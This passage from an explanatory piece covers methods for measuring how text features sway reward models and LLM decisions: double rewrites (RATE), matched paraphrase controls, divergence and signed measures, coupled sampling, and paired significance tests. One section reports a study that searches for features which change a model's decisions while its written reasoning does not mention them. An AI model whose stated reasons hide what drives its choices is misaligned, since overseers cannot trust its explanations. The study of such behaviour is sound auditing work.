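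RATE addresses this by comparing two rewrites, rather than a rewrite and the original. The rewriter changes the feature, then rewrites its own output to change the feature back. Both texts have been through the rewriter, so both should have its clean spelling and its habits of tone.

Write R(y) for the reward that a response y receives, and Re(y, w) for a rewrite of y with the feature set to w, where 1 means present and 0 absent. For a response that had the feature to begin with, the ordinary single comparison is

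R(y) − R(Re(y, 0)),

and RATE replaces it with

R(Re(Re(y, 0), 1)) − R(Re(y, 0)).

For a response that lacked the feature, RATE uses

R(Re(y, 1)) − R(Re(Re(y, 1), 0)).

Averaging the RATE differences over the n₁ responses that had the feature gives the effect on the treated, and averaging over the n₀ that lacked it gives the effect on the untreated. The average treatment effect is the weighted average of these two effects, with weights n₁/(n₀ + n₁) and n₀/(n₀ + n₁) respectively.

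In one of the paper's examples, the feature is whether a film review starts with a vowel, which should make no difference to a reward model. The original review begins "It wsa great to see smoe of my favorite stasr".

| Text | Starts with a vowel? | Typos? | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | yes | yes | −7.6 |
| Rewrite | no | no | −5.6 |
| Rewrite of the rewrite | yes | no | −5.6 |

The single comparison gives −7.6 − (−5.6) = −2.0, which would suggest that vowels lower the reward model's score. The double comparison gives −5.6 − (−5.6) = 0, because the two-point difference came from the typos.

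Reber and colleagues prove that the method works under two assumptions. The first is that the rewriter's side effects follow the same distribution whichever way it changes the feature. The second is that the reward is a sum of two parts,

R = g(w, z) + h(u),

where w is the feature, z stands for everything the rewriter never touches, such as the topic, and u for everything it might change by accident, such as spelling. Take an original that has the feature. Call its accidental properties u, those of the first rewrite u′ and those of the second u″. The three rewards are then

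- original: g(1, z) + h(u)
- first rewrite: g(0, z) + h(u′)
- second rewrite: g(1, z) + h(u″)

The effect we want is g(1, z) − g(0, z). The single comparison adds an error of h(u) − h(u′), which is negative on average if the originals are full of typos and the rewrites are not. The double comparison adds h(u″) − h(u′) instead. By the first assumption, u′ and u″ come from the same distribution, so this error averages to zero. The error for a single text can still be nonzero, so RATE is better for estimating the average effect over many texts than the effect for one text.

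Reber and colleagues paid OpenAI about $60 to rewrite 25,000 film reviews twice each, or roughly a quarter of a cent per review.

### How well the double rewrite works

To test RATE against a known answer, Reber and colleagues added typos only to reviews that started with a vowel, and raised the share of misspelt words step by step. They compared RATE with the single rewrite and with a naive estimate, which subtracts the average reward of reviews without the feature from that of reviews with it. As the typos increased, the naive and single-rewrite estimates fell further below zero, while RATE stayed close to zero. However, the test suits RATE very well, because rewriting corrects typos whether it adds or removes the feature.

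A second test replaced the reward model with a sentiment classifier and measured how much the length of a film review affects its score, which should again be close to zero. The researchers changed the mix of reviews until all the positive ones were long and all the negative ones short. The naive estimate grew with this correlation. The estimates from both rewrite methods stayed near zero, but the single-rewrite estimate drifted downwards as the correlation increased. Most of the improvement here therefore came from the first rewrite, and the second removed the remaining drift. A third test, on helpfulness and complexity, had a similar result.

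Reber and colleagues then applied RATE to well-known reward models. RATE gave much smaller effects for length than the naive estimates did, and they conclude that the models' bias towards long answers, which many researchers believe in, may be mainly an artefact of naive evaluation. One reward model, whose developers had tried to reduce length bias and other biases, had improved less than the naive estimates implied and may have started to penalise complexity.

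One of their sample texts, an answer about solid-state drives, shows how such an artefact can arise. The original runs its points together after the heading "Pros for ssd's". The longer version puts them in a list, and its reward rises from 0.134 to 0.174. When the rewriter shortens the text again, the list remains, and the reward falls only to 0.163. The estimated effect of length is 0.040 in the single comparison and 0.010 in the double comparison.

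But the shortened version also keeps an explanation that the original lacked, about drives fitting into compact devices. The second rewrite therefore did not fully restore the original, and some of the 0.030 that RATE removed may be a reward for added content. If this is common, RATE understates the effect of length as most people understand it. Comparing the word counts of the originals and the second rewrites would show how common it is. The instruction also asks for longer text with nothing else changed, which mostly tests the effect of padding. Long answers in ordinary use often contain more information, and a reward model may be right to score them higher for it.

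### When the errors do not cancel

RATE goes wrong if the side effects depend on the direction of the rewrite. Suppose that a reward model doesn't care whether a text is formal but takes off two points for typos. Asked for a formal version, the rewriter corrects every typo. Asked for a casual one, it puts typos in half the time. Formal rewrites then lose nothing on average and casual ones lose one point, so RATE credits formality with an effect of +1 that doesn't exist. A second rewrite can't fix this, because the difference returns each time the feature changes. (If casual writers really do make more typos, the typos are a mediator, and +1 might be a fair estimate of the total effect.)

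In one of the paper's own samples of this kind, a response lists what a degree in criminal justice prepares a student to do. GPT-4o made it negative by writing that the degree was *unable* to do these things, then made it positive again by removing the denial. The reward was 0.107 for the original, 0.039 for the negative version and 0.109 for the second rewrite. Comparing the negative version with the original gives an effect of 0.068, and comparing it with the second rewrite gives 0.070, so rewriting twice removed none of the effect. Both estimates may reflect how much the reward model penalizes false or useless answers more than how much it rewards cheerful ones.

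The second assumption fails if the side effects interact with the feature. Here is an invented reward model that likes politeness, but likes it less in a text full of typos:

| | Typos | No typos |
|---|---|---|
| Polite | 4 | 8 |
| Impolite | 3 | 5 |

For example, a polite text with typos might score 4. The first rewrite makes it impolite but also fixes the typos, and scores 5. The second rewrite makes it polite again, without the typos, and scores 8. Comparing the original with the first rewrite gives 4 − 5 = −1, which has the wrong sign. RATE compares the two rewrites and gets 8 − 5 = +3. An impolite version that kept the typos would score 3, so the effect of politeness on the original text is 4 − 3 = +1. RATE's estimate is correct for the text without typos, but three times too large for the original.

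Such interactions are hard to avoid when the outcome is a probability, as in the loan example. Suppose that mentioning a religion raises the log-odds of approval by 1. For a poorly written application with even odds, the chance of approval rises from 50% to 73%. If the rewriter's polish alone raises the chance to 95%, the same mention raises it only to 98%. RATE would estimate an effect of three percentage points, although the effect for the real applicants is 23 points. Using log-odds instead of probabilities removes this distortion but requires access to the model's probabilities or many repeated runs.

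The first assumption also implies that rewriting a text a second time does not polish it further. Suppose the second rewrite does add b points to each text's score. RATE then overstates the effect by b on the n₁ texts that had the feature and understates it by b on the n₀ texts that lacked it. The error in the overall average is b(n₁ − n₀)/(n₁ + n₀), which is zero if the two groups are equally large. If b = 0.5 and 80% of texts have the feature, the error is 0.3. A researcher who only removes the feature from texts that have it gets the full error of 0.5.

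### Checking the rewrites

Since RATE can't correct every side effect, the rewrites still need checking. To confirm that the feature changed, a researcher can have a separate model or classifier identify the applicant's religion from the new text alone. The same method works for features that should have stayed the same. Gat and colleagues trained small classifiers for this when they prepared rewrites as training data for their matching method, and discarded any rewrite in which another feature had changed. A program can compare numbers, names and dates, and confirm that the sentences outside the edited spans are identical.

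Subtler changes need a reader, and a language model is a less reliable one than it seems. Kaliutau (2026), in *Same Change, Different Meaning*, planted one change of meaning in each of 80 passages, such as "exactly 1.5 percent water" for "roughly 1.5 percent water". In one version the rest of the passage stayed as it was. In another, Gemma 4 reworded the rest but kept the altered sentence word for word. Four models then judged whether each version preserved the meaning of the original. Every approval was a mistake:

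| Judge | Rest unchanged | Rest reworded | Rest reworded, judge given a checklist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 45% | 79% | 24% |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 0% | 23% | 0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 16% | 78% | 1% |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 1% | 35% | 0% |

The checklist required the judge to examine every factual claim, qualification, negation, statement of possibility or frequency, and causal claim. It takes little effort to add, but it might make a judge reject sound rewrites, which Kaliutau did not test with real paraphrases. For counterfactual prompts, the checklist has to specify the one permitted change, or a judge that follows it will reject every successful edit. Arcuschin and colleagues also used a model as a judge, and it rejected 42% of their candidate concepts.

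In the same experiment, Gemma was instructed to keep every factual claim and qualification, but a review of 24 of its rewrites found a possible further change of meaning in 20. Copying the unaffected sentences is therefore much safer than asking the model to rewrite the whole text. *How Robust Is Multimodal Claim Verification to LLM Rewriting?* (2026) reports that even a request to fix the grammar changes a text's style enough to affect a model that checks claims.

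Human judgments of rewrites are not very reliable either. In that study, annotators judged 81.8% of the rewrites consistent with the originals, but they agreed with one another only slightly more than chance (a kappa of 0.25, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Guo, Marmarelis and colleagues (2024), in *Estimating Causal Effects of Text Interventions Leveraging LLMs*, compare original posts with rewrites that express more or less of something such as anger. They relied on manual inspection to check whether the rewriter introduced bias, and found no significant bias. This is weak reassurance because, as Reber and colleagues observe, people easily notice a change in the intended feature but are worse at noticing small shifts in grammar or tone.

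Reber and colleagues offer two numerical checks. The first compares the rewards of the originals with those of the second rewrites, which have the same value of the feature. If the two sets differ, the rewriter has changed something else that matters to the reward model, and the single comparison is biased. Similar rewards are less conclusive, since the answer about the criminal justice degree scored 0.107 and 0.109 even though the first rewrite had made it false. The second check changes how often the feature occurs together with some other property, as in the tests with typos and length, to see whether the estimate changes. It should not change if the errors cancel, but a researcher has to guess which property to vary.

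Smaller effects require stricter checks. Shin and Sala prove an upper bound on the error in their estimates of what sways a panel of judges. The bound grows with the sum of two errors, one from imperfect rewrites and judge noise and the other from having too few pairs, and it shrinks as the effect gets larger. More pairs reduce only the second error. If flaws in the rewrites consistently shift approval rates by three points, a measured effect of 20 points is still informative, but one of two points could come entirely from those flaws, even with a million pairs.

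## Comparing the edit with harmless edits

Even a flawless edit can change a model's answer for reasons unrelated to the target feature, because models react to almost any small change in wording. Yang and colleagues tested this on 919 diagnosis questions from MedQA, a set of medical exam questions that describe a patient and offer four answers. They used only questions in which the patient's gender should make no difference. Swapping the gendered words changed an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model's answers on 14.9% of the questions, while rewording one randomly chosen sentence without changing the patient's gender changed them on 14.1%.

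The second figure suggests that almost any edit the size of the gender swap would change about one diagnosis in seven. An auditor with only the first figure would attribute those changes to gender. A 70-billion-parameter model changed fewer answers, 7.4% after the gender swap and 6.0% after the rewording. If gender made no difference, a gap at least that large would arise by chance about 4% of the time (p = 0.038). So the larger model probably reacts to gender, but much less than the 7.4% figure suggests.

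### What a one-word edit changes

In causal inference, a variable has a single well-defined effect only if every way of setting it gives the same result. Statisticians call this condition treatment variation irrelevance. Text rarely meets it because a model may respond differently to "Mr", "he" and "Gender: male", so Yang and colleagues call every edit a compound treatment.

An edit can also change what the model infers about details the prompt leaves out. *The Illusion of Intervention* (2026) describes this problem in experiments on simulated users, where changing the treatment can also change the kind of person the model simulates. In a loan application, for example, changing "he" to "she" might lead the model to assume a different occupation. The paper proposes negative control outcomes, questions whose answers the edit should not affect. If the model's answer about the applicant's occupation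 changes with the pronoun, the effect on the loan decision may come partly from the assumed occupation.

Yang and colleagues estimate how much harmless rewording alone would change the model's output, instead of specifying the edit more narrowly or varying its wording. This accounts for sensitivity to wording but not for attributes the model infers from the edit, since rewording a sentence provides no evidence of a different occupation.

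### A paraphrase of the same size

Their procedure has five steps:

1. Edit the target feature and calculate the share of tokens that changed.
2. Have a language model paraphrase the original, keeping its meaning and changing the same share of tokens to within half a percentage point.
3. Run the model under study on the original, the edited prompt and the paraphrase.
4. For each prompt, measure how far each edit moved the answer, and subtract the paraphrase's figure from the target edit's.
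5. Test whether the average difference is greater than zero.

If d is the measure of change, x the original, x′ the edited prompt and x″ the paraphrase, the difference for prompt i is

Δᵢ = d(xᵢ, xᵢ′) − d(xᵢ, xᵢ″).

Subtracting within each prompt helps because some questions are so close that almost any edit can change the model's decision, while others are so clear that no edit will.

One of the texts is a post by a 28-year-old woman whose arms sometimes hurt when she sneezes. The gender swap changes one of its 58 tokens, so the matched paraphrase also changes one, replacing "somewhat intense ache" with "fairly intense ache".

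The paraphrase needs to match the tested edit in size because larger paraphrases change more answers. Yang and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 8B whether each of 100 patients could manage at home. Paraphrases that changed 5% of the tokens flipped 6% of the answers, and paraphrases that changed 60% flipped 14%. When the model was asked whether the patient should visit a clinic, the flip rate rose from 5% to 13%. Comparing a one-word gender swap with a paraphrase of the whole text would therefore hide a real effect, and comparing a rewrite in a more emotional style with a one-word paraphrase would make the style look influential even if it had no effect.

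Other prompts need other controls. *ACE-Align* (2026) studies prompts that describe a survey respondent, and finds that changing the respondent's education shifts the answers far more than changing irrelevant fields, such as "Respondent A" to "Respondent B". For inserted text, *Conditional Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2026) uses a neutral user message as the control, similar to the neutral sentence in Eftekharizadeh's experiment.

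The kind of harmless edit matters as well as its size. *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) measured how much several kinds lowered accuracy on six multiple-choice benchmarks. For Claude Opus 4.5, the most damaging word-level edit, such as adding typos, lowered accuracy by 6.5 percentage points on average, and the most damaging paraphrase lowered it by 0.4. For GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, the figures were 9.3 and 5.7. These losses understate the number of changed answers, because wrong answers that become right offset right ones that become wrong. A researcher who used typos as the control for a clean gender swap would require too large an effect before concluding that gender mattered. Using paraphrases can make that threshold too low. *Brittlebench* suggests that a language model's paraphrases may make questions easier by standardising the language.

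### Measuring how far an answer moves

Because the flip rate misses changes in probability that leave the same answer on top, Yang and colleagues also use the Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD), which compares the probabilities themselves. If P and Q are the model's probabilities for each possible answer before and after the edit, and M is their average, then

JSD(P, Q) = ½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(Q‖M), where KL(P‖M) = Σₖ P(k) log₂[P(k)/M(k)].

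KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, another common measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ. JSD is 0 when P and Q are identical and 1 when they have no answer in common.

Suppose the probability of "yes" falls from 0.95 to 0.85. The average distribution M gives "yes" 0.90 and "no" 0.10. Then KL(P‖M) is 0.95 × log₂(0.95/0.90) + 0.05 × log₂(0.05/0.10), or about 0.024. The same calculation for Q gives 0.018, so the JSD is about 0.021. Compare this with a much smaller change around the halfway mark:

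| Probability of "yes" | Does the answer flip? | JSD | Change in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 → 0.85 | no | 0.021 | −1.21 |
| 0.52 → 0.48 | yes | 0.001 | −0.16 |

The flip rate counts only the second change, although the first is about 18 times as large by JSD. *The Probabilities Also Matter* (2024) made a similar argument earlier about tests of models' explanations.

JSD shows how far an answer moved but not which way. For direction, Yang and colleagues use a regression coefficient. Let dᵢ be +1 if the edit makes person i female and −1 if it makes them male, and let Δᵢ now be the log-odds of a chosen answer on the edited prompt minus its log-odds on the paraphrase. They fit

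Δᵢ = β dᵢ + error,

which makes β the average of dᵢΔᵢ. If swaps to female lower the log-odds by 0.6 and swaps to male raise them by 0.4, and there are equally many of each, β is −0.5. The remaining shift of −0.1, which is the same in both directions, cancels out. It could come from some side effect of swapping words.

Yang and colleagues compared how well the measures detect an effect by adding random shifts of known size to a model's real log-odds. JSD nearly always detected moderate shifts, while the flip rate detected them hardly more often than the 5% expected by chance. Part of this advantage comes from the simulation's design, which computed JSD from the exact probabilities and the flip rate from randomly drawn answers. But a researcher with access to the probabilities would have the same advantage.

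Those probabilities usually describe only the first token of the answer and may not match what the model would write in full. *Flaw or Artifact?* (Hua, Tang and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models with 12 prompt templates and found that much of their apparent sensitivity came from scoring methods, including likelihood scoring and rigid answer matching. Checking the probabilities against a sample of full answers is therefore worthwhile.

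### Earlier findings, tested again

*The MedPerturb Dataset* (2025) contains medical cases with edited versions. According to Yang and colleagues, the paper concluded that gender and writing style influence language models more than they influence human experts. Yang and colleagues ran 100 of the cases through the 8- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1. They used four edits: swapping the patient's gender, removing it, adding uncertain phrases such as "I think", and adding colourful language such as "really" and exclamations. Each model answered three yes-or-no questions per case, about managing at home, visiting a clinic, and needing resources such as lab tests.

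The edits were compared with matched paraphrases on five measures of change, for 120 comparisons in total. Only five were significant after a correction for multiple tests, all for colourful language on the smaller model. On the question about managing at home, colourful language flipped the answer 17 percentage points more often than the paraphrases did. Neither gender edit had a significant effect on either model.

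Yang and colleagues repeated the comparison with a simpler control, which added the sentence "A family member came with me to the appointment" at the start. Colourful language now seemed to cause 26 points of extra flips on the smaller model and 10 on the larger one, and uncertain language also had significant effects. Both style edits typically changed more than half of the tokens, far more than the added sentence did, so the size of the edit probably caused much of the apparent effect. The gender edits still had no significant effect.

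The matching worked much better for small edits. For the two gender edits, 196 of 200 paraphrases came within half a point of the target. For edits that changed more than 20% of the tokens, only 43 of 196 did, and the rest changed too little. Comparing an edit with a paraphrase that changes too little makes the edit's effect look stronger, so the one positive finding is somewhat less secure than the null results for gender. But half of the paraphrases for colourful language reached at least 97% of their target, so the mismatch is unlikely to explain the whole 17 points.

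*Sense and Sensitivity* (2026) instead compares models' sensitivity with that of physicians. This helps show whether a model is steadier than the physicians it would advise, but it can't distinguish a reaction to gender from a reaction to wording.

Yang and colleagues also re-examined DiscrimEval, a discrimination test that asks models for yes-or-no decisions about people. They compared 14 profiles with a reference profile of a white man aged 60, across 70 scenarios. On the larger Llama model, describing the person as Black raised the log-odds of "yes" by 1.00 on average, enough to move an even chance to 73%. But none of the 14 profiles differed significantly from matched paraphrases on any of the five measures for either model.

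To check that the method could detect a real effect, they swapped the patient's gender and asked "Is this patient male?" The answer flipped in 87% of cases for the smaller model and 96% for the larger one, far above the rates for paraphrases. They then raised the patient's age by one year and asked the same question. Four of the five measures showed no significant effect on the smaller model, and the fifth was borderline (p = 0.046). These checks rule out gross errors, but the gender swap changed nearly every answer, so detecting its effect is only weak evidence that the method can find a modest bias.

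Yang and colleagues ran a harder test on 4,472 biographies from the Bias-in-Bios dataset, with equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses. They swapped the gender in each and asked two Qwen3 models for the person's profession. Changing a biography to female lowered the log-odds of "professor" by about 0.5 for both models. Gender swaps flipped only 0.6 to 0.7 percentage points more answers than paraphrases did, because the models were very confident about most biographies. A shift of 0.5 lowers a probability of 50% to 38%, but it makes almost no difference when the log-odds are around 15. On a smaller set of 1,724 biographies, the extra flips were no longer significant for the 8-billion-parameter model, but the regression still detected the shift.

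### Size and direction

A target edit can flip decisions no more often than a paraphrase and still have a biased effect. Suppose that paraphrases flip 14% of decisions, half in each direction. A gender swap also flips 14%, with 12 percentage points against women and two in their favour. The flip rates are identical, but the swap produces a net shift of ten points against women.

Unsigned measures are also poor at detecting a consistent shift amid noise. Suppose that rewording moves the log-odds up or down at random, with a standard deviation of 1, and that changing the gender adds a constant 0.5. The root mean square shift is then √(1² + 0.5²) = 1.12, only 12% larger than for rewording alone. For small shifts, JSD is roughly proportional to the squared shift. Over 100 prompts, the average squared shift would exceed that of the paraphrases by only about one standard error, so a test would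 usually miss the difference. The average signed shift would be 0.5 with a standard error of 0.1, so a test would almost always detect it.

This weakens the re-analysis of DiscrimEval. All five measures used there ignore direction, although the original concern was that models favour some groups. Yang and colleagues had the log-odds for each profile and its paraphrase, so they could have tested whether the average shift of 1.00 for Black profiles exceeded the average shift for paraphrases. Without that test, their result shows that the profiles didn't change the answers more than paraphrases did, but it doesn't rule out a consistent preference.

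*EQUITRIAGE* (Young and Matthews, 2026) found this pattern in a real model. Models rated the urgency of patients in 9,346 pairs of emergency descriptions on a five-level scale. Replacing the patient's name with another of the same gender and race changed 9.9% of DeepSeek-V3.1's ratings, and changing only the gender and pronouns changed 11.0%. But the changes from the name swap were almost evenly balanced, while in the gender swap the woman received the less urgent rating in about 6.7% of pairs and the man in about 4.3%, a ratio of 1.57. When the gender and name changed together, the ratio rose to 2.15.

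Signed measures need a harmless control too, since rewording can push answers in a consistent direction. Yang and colleagues found this when they repeated a study of racial bias in pain treatment with GPT-2 Large. Of 28 comparisons between demographic groups, five showed a significant difference in the probability of refusing treatment. But 18 of 28 matched paraphrases shifted that probability significantly, and adding a sentence did so in all eight groups. In a separate regression, the model seemed more likely to refuse treatment to Asian patients than to white patients when the control was an added sentence (p < 0.001), but the effect disappeared when the control was a matched paraphrase.

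### Sampling noise and sensitivity to wording

Running the same prompt repeatedly measures sampling noise but not sensitivity to wording. Yang and colleagues sampled ten answers to each version of the MedPerturb cases and tested whether the edits changed answers more often than rerunning the same prompt did. The changes exceeded sampling noise in 14 of 24 combinations of edit, question and model. In 12 of those 14, no measure showed a significant difference between the edits and matched paraphrases.

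So an auditor who controlled only for sampling noise would have reported 14 effects instead of two. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that part of the reduction may come from the tests themselves. The sampling test checks whether the edit has any effect, while the paraphrase test checks whether its effect is larger than another edit's, which is harder to establish.

Setting the temperature to zero doesn't always remove sampling noise. In one test, Young and Matthews removed the name, age and gender from both versions of each patient description. This should have made the two versions identical, but DeepSeek-V3.1 still rated 11.9% of the pairs differently at temperature zero, compared with 12.0% when names and genders were included. Most of its flips were therefore probably run-to-run variation, not a response to gender or wording. The direction of the flips did depend on gender, since the ratio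 fell from 2.15 to 1.00 without the identifying details.

Gemini-3-Flash's results looked quite different, possibly because some came from a different hosting service. The model changed its rating on only 2 of 499 descriptions when Young and Matthews ran the same text twice, but on 18.5% after a same-gender name swap and 19.2% after a gender swap. Alone, these figures would suggest that it was very sensitive to wording and no more sensitive to gender than to names. But changing the name and gender together altered only 11.7% of ratings, fewer than either change alone. Young and Matthews had run the single changes through a different service from the main experiment. If they compared those ratings with originals from the main experiment, differences between the services would have increased the number of changed ratings. Running the original, the target edit and the harmless edit through the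 same service, in mixed order, avoids this problem.

### Sharing the random draws

Coupled sampling removes much of the sampling noise by using the same random draws for both prompts. To choose a token, the sampler adds a random number to the logarithm of each candidate's probability and picks the highest total. If the random numbers come from the Gumbel distribution, this method chooses each token with exactly its original probability. *Gumbel Machine* (2026) describes recording these numbers and reusing them after changing the prompt.

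Suppose a model approves a loan application 70% of the time without a sentence about religion and 90% of the time with it. Suppose also that the random numbers are 0.1 for "approve" and 1.2 for "reject" in both cases. Without the sentence, the totals are ln 0.7 + 0.1 = −0.26 for "approve" and ln 0.3 + 1.2 = 0.00 for "reject", so the model rejects. With it, they are ln 0.9 + 0.1 = −0.01 and ln 0.1 + 1.2 = −1.10, so the model approves. Since the random numbers are the same, the change in probabilities must have caused this flip.

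With two possible answers, sharing the draws makes the disagreement rate equal to the difference between the two probabilities:

| Chance of approval without and with the sentence | Disagreement with separate draws | Disagreement with shared draws |
|---|---|---|
| 70% and 70% | 42% | 0% |
| 70% and 90% | 34% | 20% |

The average effect stays the same, since each run on its own still follows the model's probabilities, but it takes fewer runs to estimate. For decisions A and B on the two prompts, coded as 0 or 1,

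Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 Cov(A, B).

Separate draws make the covariance zero, so the variance in the second row is 0.21 + 0.09 = 0.30. Shared draws reduce it to 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16, so a researcher needs about half as many pairs for the same precision. *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation* (Corvelo Benz, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025) used shared draws to compare different models on the same prompts and needed up to 75% fewer samples. The same formula applies when comparing two prompts on one model.

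Running both prompts with the same random seed is sometimes enough to give them matching random draws. *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models* (Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues, 2024) changes a word partway through the model's own output, where reusing the seed would no longer produce matching draws, so it saves the state of the random number generator at every token. *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (2024) infers the draws afterwards, which is necessary only when nobody recorded them.

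Coupling works best for short answers. Once two long outputs differ by a word, the same draws apply to different contexts, and the texts can diverge. In an example from Chatzi and colleagues, Llama 3 wrote a story about Captain Lyra, who finds treasure and ends up alone. When they changed her name to Maeve and reused the draws, the story began almost identically but ended with the captain reunited with her lost love. The name should have been irrelevant, so coupling can't replace a harmless control. The two work well together if the researcher uses the same draws for the original, the target edit and the paraphrase.

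### When the test finds nothing

A non-significant result may only mean that the sample was too small. Suppose that in 100 cases a gender swap truly flips 20% of answers and a paraphrase 10%. The standard error of the difference is about five points, and the corrected threshold for MedPerturb requires a difference of about 13 points, so the study would miss this ten-point effect roughly three times out of four. Even with the 919 MedQA questions, the 95% confidence interval for the difference on the smaller model runs from about −2 to +3 points, judging from the reported p-value, so gender might still add three points of flips. Auditors should report this interval and compare it with the smallest effect they would care about.

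The paraphrase may also change the meaning. A "fairly intense" ache arguably sounds worse than a "somewhat intense" one, and a doctor might respond to the difference. The paraphrase's effect then includes a legitimate response to new information, so the target edit needs a larger effect to stand out. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that this makes their test conservative. A conservative test is less likely to report an effect that isn't there, but in an audit for discrimination it can also miss real bias.

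It is unclear how often paraphrases change the meaning enough to matter. Romanou and colleagues, relying mostly on a language model as the judge, found that 99.8% of the harmless edits they checked kept all crucial information. But they required only that the correct answer stay the same and that the question remain answerable. A paraphrase can meet that standard and still make a patient sound slightly more ill. Using several paraphrases per prompt would help, because a real effect of the target edit should stand out from the effects of most paraphrases, and a single bad paraphrase would be recognizable as an outlier.

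Closed models often provide no probabilities, so a researcher has to estimate JSD from repeated answers. Collecting ten answers to each of three versions of 919 questions takes 27,570 runs. Each edit needs the same number of answers, because random variation makes the estimated JSD positive even for identical prompts, and this bias grows as the number of answers falls. Estimating JSD reliably for a single prompt takes many more answers per version, which is a serious obstacle for anyone who wants influence labels for individual training examples.

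For open-ended text, *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models* (Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar, 2025) proposes a test that needs only the model's answers. The test takes several answers to the original prompt and several to the edited one, and converts each into an embedding that represents its meaning. It then measures how much the similarities among the original answers differ from those between original and edited answers. To estimate the difference chance would produce, it shuffles the answers between the two groups many times and recalculates the difference each time. The p-value is the share of shuffles that give a difference at least as large as the observed one.

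This test controls only for sampling noise, so a harmless paraphrase can also give a significant result. To isolate the target feature's effect, a researcher should also run the test on matched paraphrases and compare how much each edit changes the answers. Rauba and colleagues also note that a non-significant result means only that the chosen similarity measure detected no change. An embedding may place "approve the loan" and "do not approve the loan" close together, so for decisions it is safer to extract the verdict from each answer and compare how often each one occurs.

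## Searching automatically for features that matter

An auditor who tests only gender, race and religion cannot find the effects of other features. Arcuschin and colleagues therefore had language models propose the features as well as write the edits. They were looking for features that affect a model's decisions but that its written reasoning doesn't mention. Their three tasks used 1,336 résumés, 2,500 loan applications and 1,500 university applications. They tested seven models from 2025, including GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.

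### From 30 inputs to a list of edits

The search works like this:

1. Sort the inputs into ten clusters of similar texts and pick three from each.
2. Show these 30 to a capable model, OpenAI's o3, and ask which features might sway a biased human evaluator. For each feature, o3 also writes one instruction for adding it and one for removing it.
3. Merge duplicates, then have a cheaper model follow both instructions on each input, which gives a pair of versions.
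4. Have a judge, GPT-5.2, rate up to 100 pairs per feature, and drop the feature if fewer than 75% of them isolate it well.
5. Run the model under study on unedited inputs, and drop any feature that it cites as a reason in more than 30% of its responses.
6. Run it on both versions of 200 inputs, and double the number at each later stage. Drop a feature if the model cites it in more than 30% of the responses where the decision flipped.
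7. After each stage, test whether flips in one direction outnumber flips in the other by more than chance would explain.

For hiring, o3 proposed 260 features. Three were duplicates, the judge rejected 167, and 90 went on to the tests. With GPT-4.1, 59 of the 90 dropped out because the model openly cited them and 25 because they showed no significant effect, which left six.

Dropping openly cited features makes sense when searching for hidden biases, but it removes the largest effects. In one hiring test, living near the workplace raised the acceptance rate by 20 percentage points, and in another, a stated willingness to learn raised it by 18. The search discarded both features because the models discussed them. An auditor who wants to find everything that drives a decision should turn this filter off. The filter also makes verbose models look less biased. Grok 4.1 Fast often comments on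 an applicant's likely ethnicity, sometimes only to call it irrelevant, and the filter counts even those remarks as citing the feature.

### What the judge rejects

The judge rejected 235 of 556 features, or 42%. It rejected 65% for hiring, where edits to a résumé easily change the applicant's qualifications, compared with 27% for admissions and 20% for loans. Résumé length failed because the shortened versions lost achievements as well as words. Age failed because the edits made applicants look older by adding jobs from 20 years ago, which also gave them more experience. The hiring results therefore don't measure the effect of these versions of length or age. Adding a date of birth might have been a cleaner test of age.

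To check the judge, one of the researchers rated 75 pairs on the same five-point scale. The researcher's rating was within one point of the judge's for 80% of the pairs. This agreement is weaker than it sounds, because two random ratings would be that close 52% of the time. The cutoff between acceptable and unacceptable pairs is also between three and four, so a one-point difference can change whether a pair counts as acceptable.

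Some confounded edits remained. In a pair meant to vary only the tone of a loan application, the casual applicant wants money for a holiday to "just relax and have some great times", while the formal applicant wants money for a holiday for "my family and me". Gemma 3 27B rejected the casual version and approved the formal one, but the edit had also added a mention of the applicant's family.

### Counting the flips

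The search uses McNemar's test, which compares the number of flips in each direction. Suppose a model judges 1,000 loan applications with and without a sentence about religion:

| | Approved without the sentence | Rejected without the sentence |
|---|---|---|
| **Approved with the sentence** | 600 | 70 |
| **Rejected with the sentence** | 40 | 290 |

The decision stayed the same for 890 applications, so the test ignores them. If the sentence had no systematic effect, each of the other 110 would be equally likely to flip either way, like a coin toss. The expected split is 55 to 55, with a standard deviation of √110/2, or about 5.2. A count of 70 is 2.9 standard deviations above that. With b and c for the two counts, the usual formula is

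χ² = (b − c)²/(b + c) = (70 − 40)²/110 = 8.2,

which gives a p-value of 0.004. The effect size is (70 − 40)/1,000, or three percentage points.

Pairing makes the test much more sensitive. If the researcher had instead compared 1,000 applications containing the sentence to 1,000 different ones without it, approval rates of 67% and 64% would have given a p-value of about 0.16.

Only 67% of the biases reported by Arcuschin and colleagues have a 95% confidence interval that excludes zero, although all of them passed a much stricter test. This is because their formula for the intervals treats the two versions of each application as if they came from separate groups of applicants. For example, Claude Sonnet 4 approved loans 6.0 points more often when the applicant belonged to an ethnic minority, with a reported interval of 2.7 to 9.3. The p-value and the sample of 1,490 applications imply that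 the decision flipped in favor of the minority applicant roughly 120 times and against them roughly 30 times. An interval that accounts for the pairing would run from about 4.4 to 7.6.

### Testing many features at once

At the usual threshold of 0.05, testing 100 features that have no effect would produce about five false alarms. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, which here gives 0.0005. The chance of one or more false alarms is then at most 5%. The sentence about religion, with a p-value of 0.004, would no longer count as significant. The same flip rates in 2,000 applications would give a p-value of about 0.00005, which is below the corrected threshold.

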